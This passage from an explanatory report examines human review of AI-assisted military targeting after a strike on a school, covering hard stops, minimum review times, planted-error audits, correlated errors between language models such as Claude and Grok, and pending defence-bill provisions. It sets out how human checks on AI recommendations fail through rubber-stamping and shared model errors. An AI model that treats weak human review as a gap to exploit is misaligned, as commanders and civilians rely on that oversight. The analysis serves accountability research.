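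A stop works better than a warning. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to work as usual or to face an almost unavoidable stop when they tried to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians dropped the order in 57 percent of cases with the stop and 14 percent without it. But the researchers ended the trial early because the stop had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

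A headquarters faces much the same choice as in that trial. An old record on a fixed target should probably trigger a hold that only fresh evidence can lift, since a strike on a building can usually wait. The same hold on a missile launcher could get soldiers killed. Holds also have to be rare, because if half the targets in a country trigger one, commanders will demand a button that releases them all.

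Minimum review times have less evidence behind them. The 30-second wait in the Harvard experiment came before the advice appeared, which is different from making someone look at a target for 30 seconds before approving it. At a thousand cases a day, a two-minute minimum would require 33 hours of work, or about four reviewers. It would rule out the 20-second glance, but nobody can force a person to think for the other 100 seconds. It also wouldn't have helped B. much, since his instructions required him only to establish that the target was male. The main benefit may be that a minimum time limits how many cases a commander can make each reviewer process in an hour.

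### What an auditor could measure

An auditor with access to the computer logs could find out a good deal without interviewing anyone. Four measures are fairly easy to collect.

| Measure | What would be worrying | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Approvals faster than anyone could read the evidence | A file can be open while nobody is reading it |
| Share rejected | No rejections from a tool known to make mistakes | It depends on how good the tool is |
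| Evidence opened | Approvals by people who never opened a source | Clicking is easy once people know it counts |
| Planted errors caught | Reviewers approve many of them | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

Bahner's experiment supports the third measure. She recorded which readings participants looked at before accepting the aid's diagnosis, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked less. In a targeting cell, the log could show whether the reviewer opened the image, how old the image was, and whether anyone looked at the house next door.

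Officials are most likely to quote the rejection rate, but a low rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching the software's mistakes. Suppose two headquarters each reject 2 percent of recommendations. In the first, the software is wrong 2 percent of the time and reviewers catch every mistake. In the second, it is wrong 10 percent of the time and reviewers catch a fifth of the mistakes, so they approve 80 bad targets in every thousand recommendations.

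A little algebra shows what is missing. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject, and f the share of correct ones that they also reject. The overall rejection rate r is then

r = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The log gives only r. If the auditor slips in some cases known to be wrong and some known to be right, the reviewers' answers to those give c and f. The auditor can then work out the software's error rate in real use:

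e = (r − f) / (c − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose reviewers reject 4 percent of all recommendations, half of the planted errors and 1 percent of the planted correct cases. The software is then wrong about 6 percent of the time, and about 31 bad targets per thousand recommendations get through. The estimate is sensitive to the rejection rate for correct cases. If reviewers had rejected 3 percent of the planted correct cases, the estimated error rate would be about 2 percent. The auditor therefore needs to plant many correct cases as well as wrong ones. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones.

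### Lessons from airport security

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for decades. A program called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports the image or lets it pass, the program reveals that it was a test. Supervisors learn how often each screener catches the fakes, and screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would.

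The second effect matters because people are bad at finding things they almost never see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search artificial baggage images for weapons and tools. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. A reviewer whose software is right 99 percent of the time is in much the same position, so reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as the software improves. Wolfe's team later found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback could improve performance in the long stretches that followed. A targeting cell could run such a drill at the start of each shift.

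Airports have also learned not to rely on planted images alone. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, although the checkpoints had used projected images for years. A fake image tests whether the person at the screen notices a shape, but not the metal detector, the hand search, or what colleagues do after an alarm. For targeting, the equivalent would be to put an outdated record into a test copy of the whole system and see whether anything stops it.

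Testing reviewers with planted errors also requires a large sample. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74 and 85 percent. A headquarters that added 20 planted errors to its thousand cases a day would have 200 after ten days. This would add ten hours of review a day if each case gets half an hour. Two hundred tests are enough to judge the cell as a whole, but giving each of 63 reviewers 20 tests would take about two months at that rate.

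An aircraft might attack a fake target that an officer approves, whereas a fake bomb that an airport screener misses does no harm. So a test case should never contain real coordinates or be able to move past the reviewer's screen. Reviewers might also come to treat every odd case as a test and become less careful, expecting someone else to catch any mistake. No armed force appears to have published results from planted errors in a working targeting cell, which is unfortunate because few other measures would give outsiders as much information.

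### What Central Command changed

After the school strike, Central Command worked with Palantir and the Maven office on dozens of software changes, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information about civilian activity around targets, and has strengthened procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own.

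These changes address the right problem, but they provide a second check only if the software compares the military record with something made by someone else for another purpose, such as a new satellite image or a public map. Rereading the same record and finding it consistent adds no independent evidence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a similar proposal by targeting experts, in which a program would compare each target with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This would take few resources and would have had a decent chance of catching the school. Public maps also contain errors, and an enemy could label a barracks as a kindergarten, so an anomaly should prompt a closer look and not decide the case.

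Using a different AI model for the second check would help less than it seems. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had built them. Maven has used more than one company's model. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, contributed to Maven's work on 2,000 targets in 96 hours of the Iran war. If Claude and Grok both identify a building as an IRGC facility, they may be making the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent identifications would be.

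Two weaknesses remain even if the comparison is good. First, Maven cannot correct the official databases, so a person still has to carry a correction from one system to another, and the 2019 note about the school failed at that step. Second, reviewers may take the absence of a flag as clearance. Skitka's training did not fix errors of this kind, and reviewers will find the absence of a flag more convincing once the tool has flagged several real mistakes.

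An auditor could test all this fairly directly by taking several hundred sites whose use has changed and putting their old labels into a test copy of Maven. The auditor would count how many of the labels Maven flags, then how many of the rest a person catches. If people catch a much smaller share of the labels Maven missed than of old labels in general, the two checks tend to miss the same ones.

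### The hearing and the defence bill

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) is the official notice of a congressional hearing on 16 September. The commission is a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives that can hold hearings but cannot advance legislation. The five witnesses listed came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university; none came from the Pentagon or Palantir. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

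One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later went further, telling O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, some of the pressure on reviewers brings no military benefit, and slowing down would do less harm than commanders fear. But one disappointing war can't establish that, because the first night's strikes may have worked as intended while the strategy failed for other reasons.

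Congress has more influence through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Six proposals on military AI came before the Senate in May and June. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly got a provision on human authority over lethal force into the Senate bill. Just Security compares the proposals with the House and Senate bills as they stood in July.

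| Provision | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Senate, section 1647 | Commanders and operators can supervise, intervene in or end the use of force; two risk tiers; realistic testing; a store of incident reports |
| Senate, section 1653 | Rules that keep the use of force under an accountable human chain of command |
| House, section 1502 | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
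| House, section 1524 | An update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to cover AI that influences decisions on force |

Section 1647 covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and section 1524 would extend the directive to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" such decisions. Either would narrow a large gap, because the directive now barely covers the software used to compile target lists. The Senate bill would also require training in how to question and override a system's output.

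None of the provisions in the table specifies how long a review should take or what the reviewer must see. Just Security criticises the Senate proposals for this and for not addressing the pace of operations. Most would record technical failures, but few would require anyone to report civilian harm or cases in which people relied too much on the software. An incident store built that way might have no entry for Minab, since Maven did roughly what its designers intended with the record it had. Kelly's separate bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, which an auditor would need to calculate any of the measures above.

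The provisions are not yet law. The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on that bill and the one the committee had approved in June. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House released a version the same day. Negotiators can drop or rewrite any section of either bill, and both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it.

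### Do oversight rules excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, would expect little from most of these provisions. In a 2022 article he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what such policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can point to the person who approves each output instead of justifying the system it bought, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

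Targeting fits his argument well. Cooper answered questions about AI in the Iran war by stressing that humans make the final decision. The Israeli military answered questions about Lavender by describing what its analysts must do, and neither statement included an error rate.

Green wants agencies to show, with evidence, that the tool is suitable and that the planned oversight works before they may use either. He doesn't propose removing human reviewers. Doing so would leave the same flawed tool with one fewer check, and even a reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors saves lives. His requirement seems right for software that builds lists of fixed targets in peacetime, when there is time for tests. It is harder to apply in the second week of a war, when a commander will use whatever is available and the alternative may be a worse process that nobody has tested either.

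### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish wrote in 2019 that the human in an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over and so protecting the system and its makers. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

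That case also shows the difficulty with her argument. Investigators found that the driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone. If operators knew they would never be held responsible for a failure, some would check less. Elish's argument is strongest when the operator could not have done better, as with an approver who gets eight seconds and an old label.

The military record on who takes the blame is mixed. Central Command announced no punishment after a Patriot battery shot down the Navy jet, so the crew did not take the blame, but it is hard to say who did. Crootof describes this kind of loophole, in which an honest accident may leave nobody liable and the victims with no right to compensation. She wants civilians to be compensated for wartime accidents without proof of a crime, which would also make the institution that chose the process pay.

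Senator Adam Schiff's proposed *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would instead make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, according to Just Security. If that commander also sets the pace and the staffing, the rule holds the person who makes those choices responsible. But if a headquarters designates the captain on night shift, the law will put the blame on someone with little control over either, which is the problem Elish calls a crumple zone.

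### When review costs lives

The opposite worry is that human review can cause deaths. In July 2002 two aircraft were on a collision course over southern Germany. The pilots of one, a Russian airliner, received an automatic instruction to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller, the aircraft collided, and 71 people died. Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a system in its F-16s that takes over the controls when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. It acts without the pilot's permission because the pilot may be unconscious. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

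Broader evidence partly supports this. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse, on average, than whichever of them was better alone. Adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better alone, but the combination tended to beat both when the person was better.

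In targeting, a reviewer who overrules a more accurate classifier may spare a launcher that is later used to kill a family, or may choose a worse target. Delay also harms people, who are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. An army that takes these harms seriously would have to accept that more review sometimes makes outcomes worse, as it very likely does in missile defence.

For attacks on buildings and people, nobody has shown which side of Vaccaro's line the software is on. A fair test would compare it with a rested analyst who has a current image, on the kinds of target that actually occur, including schools that used to be barracks. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill made a similar test a condition for waiving its ban on lethal autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human judgement. The error rate could not exceed that of trained human operators. That condition is sensible, but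 an average error rate could still hide a weakness on such schools.

The F-16 system also differs from a targeting program in that it acts alone to prevent a crash, and a false alarm means a few seconds of unwanted climb for the pilot. The closest equivalent in targeting is software that can stop a strike on its own, while a person still has to approve one. Most of the evidence that automation saves lives supports letting software stop strikes this way, but commanders have been much slower to ask for this than for faster target lists.
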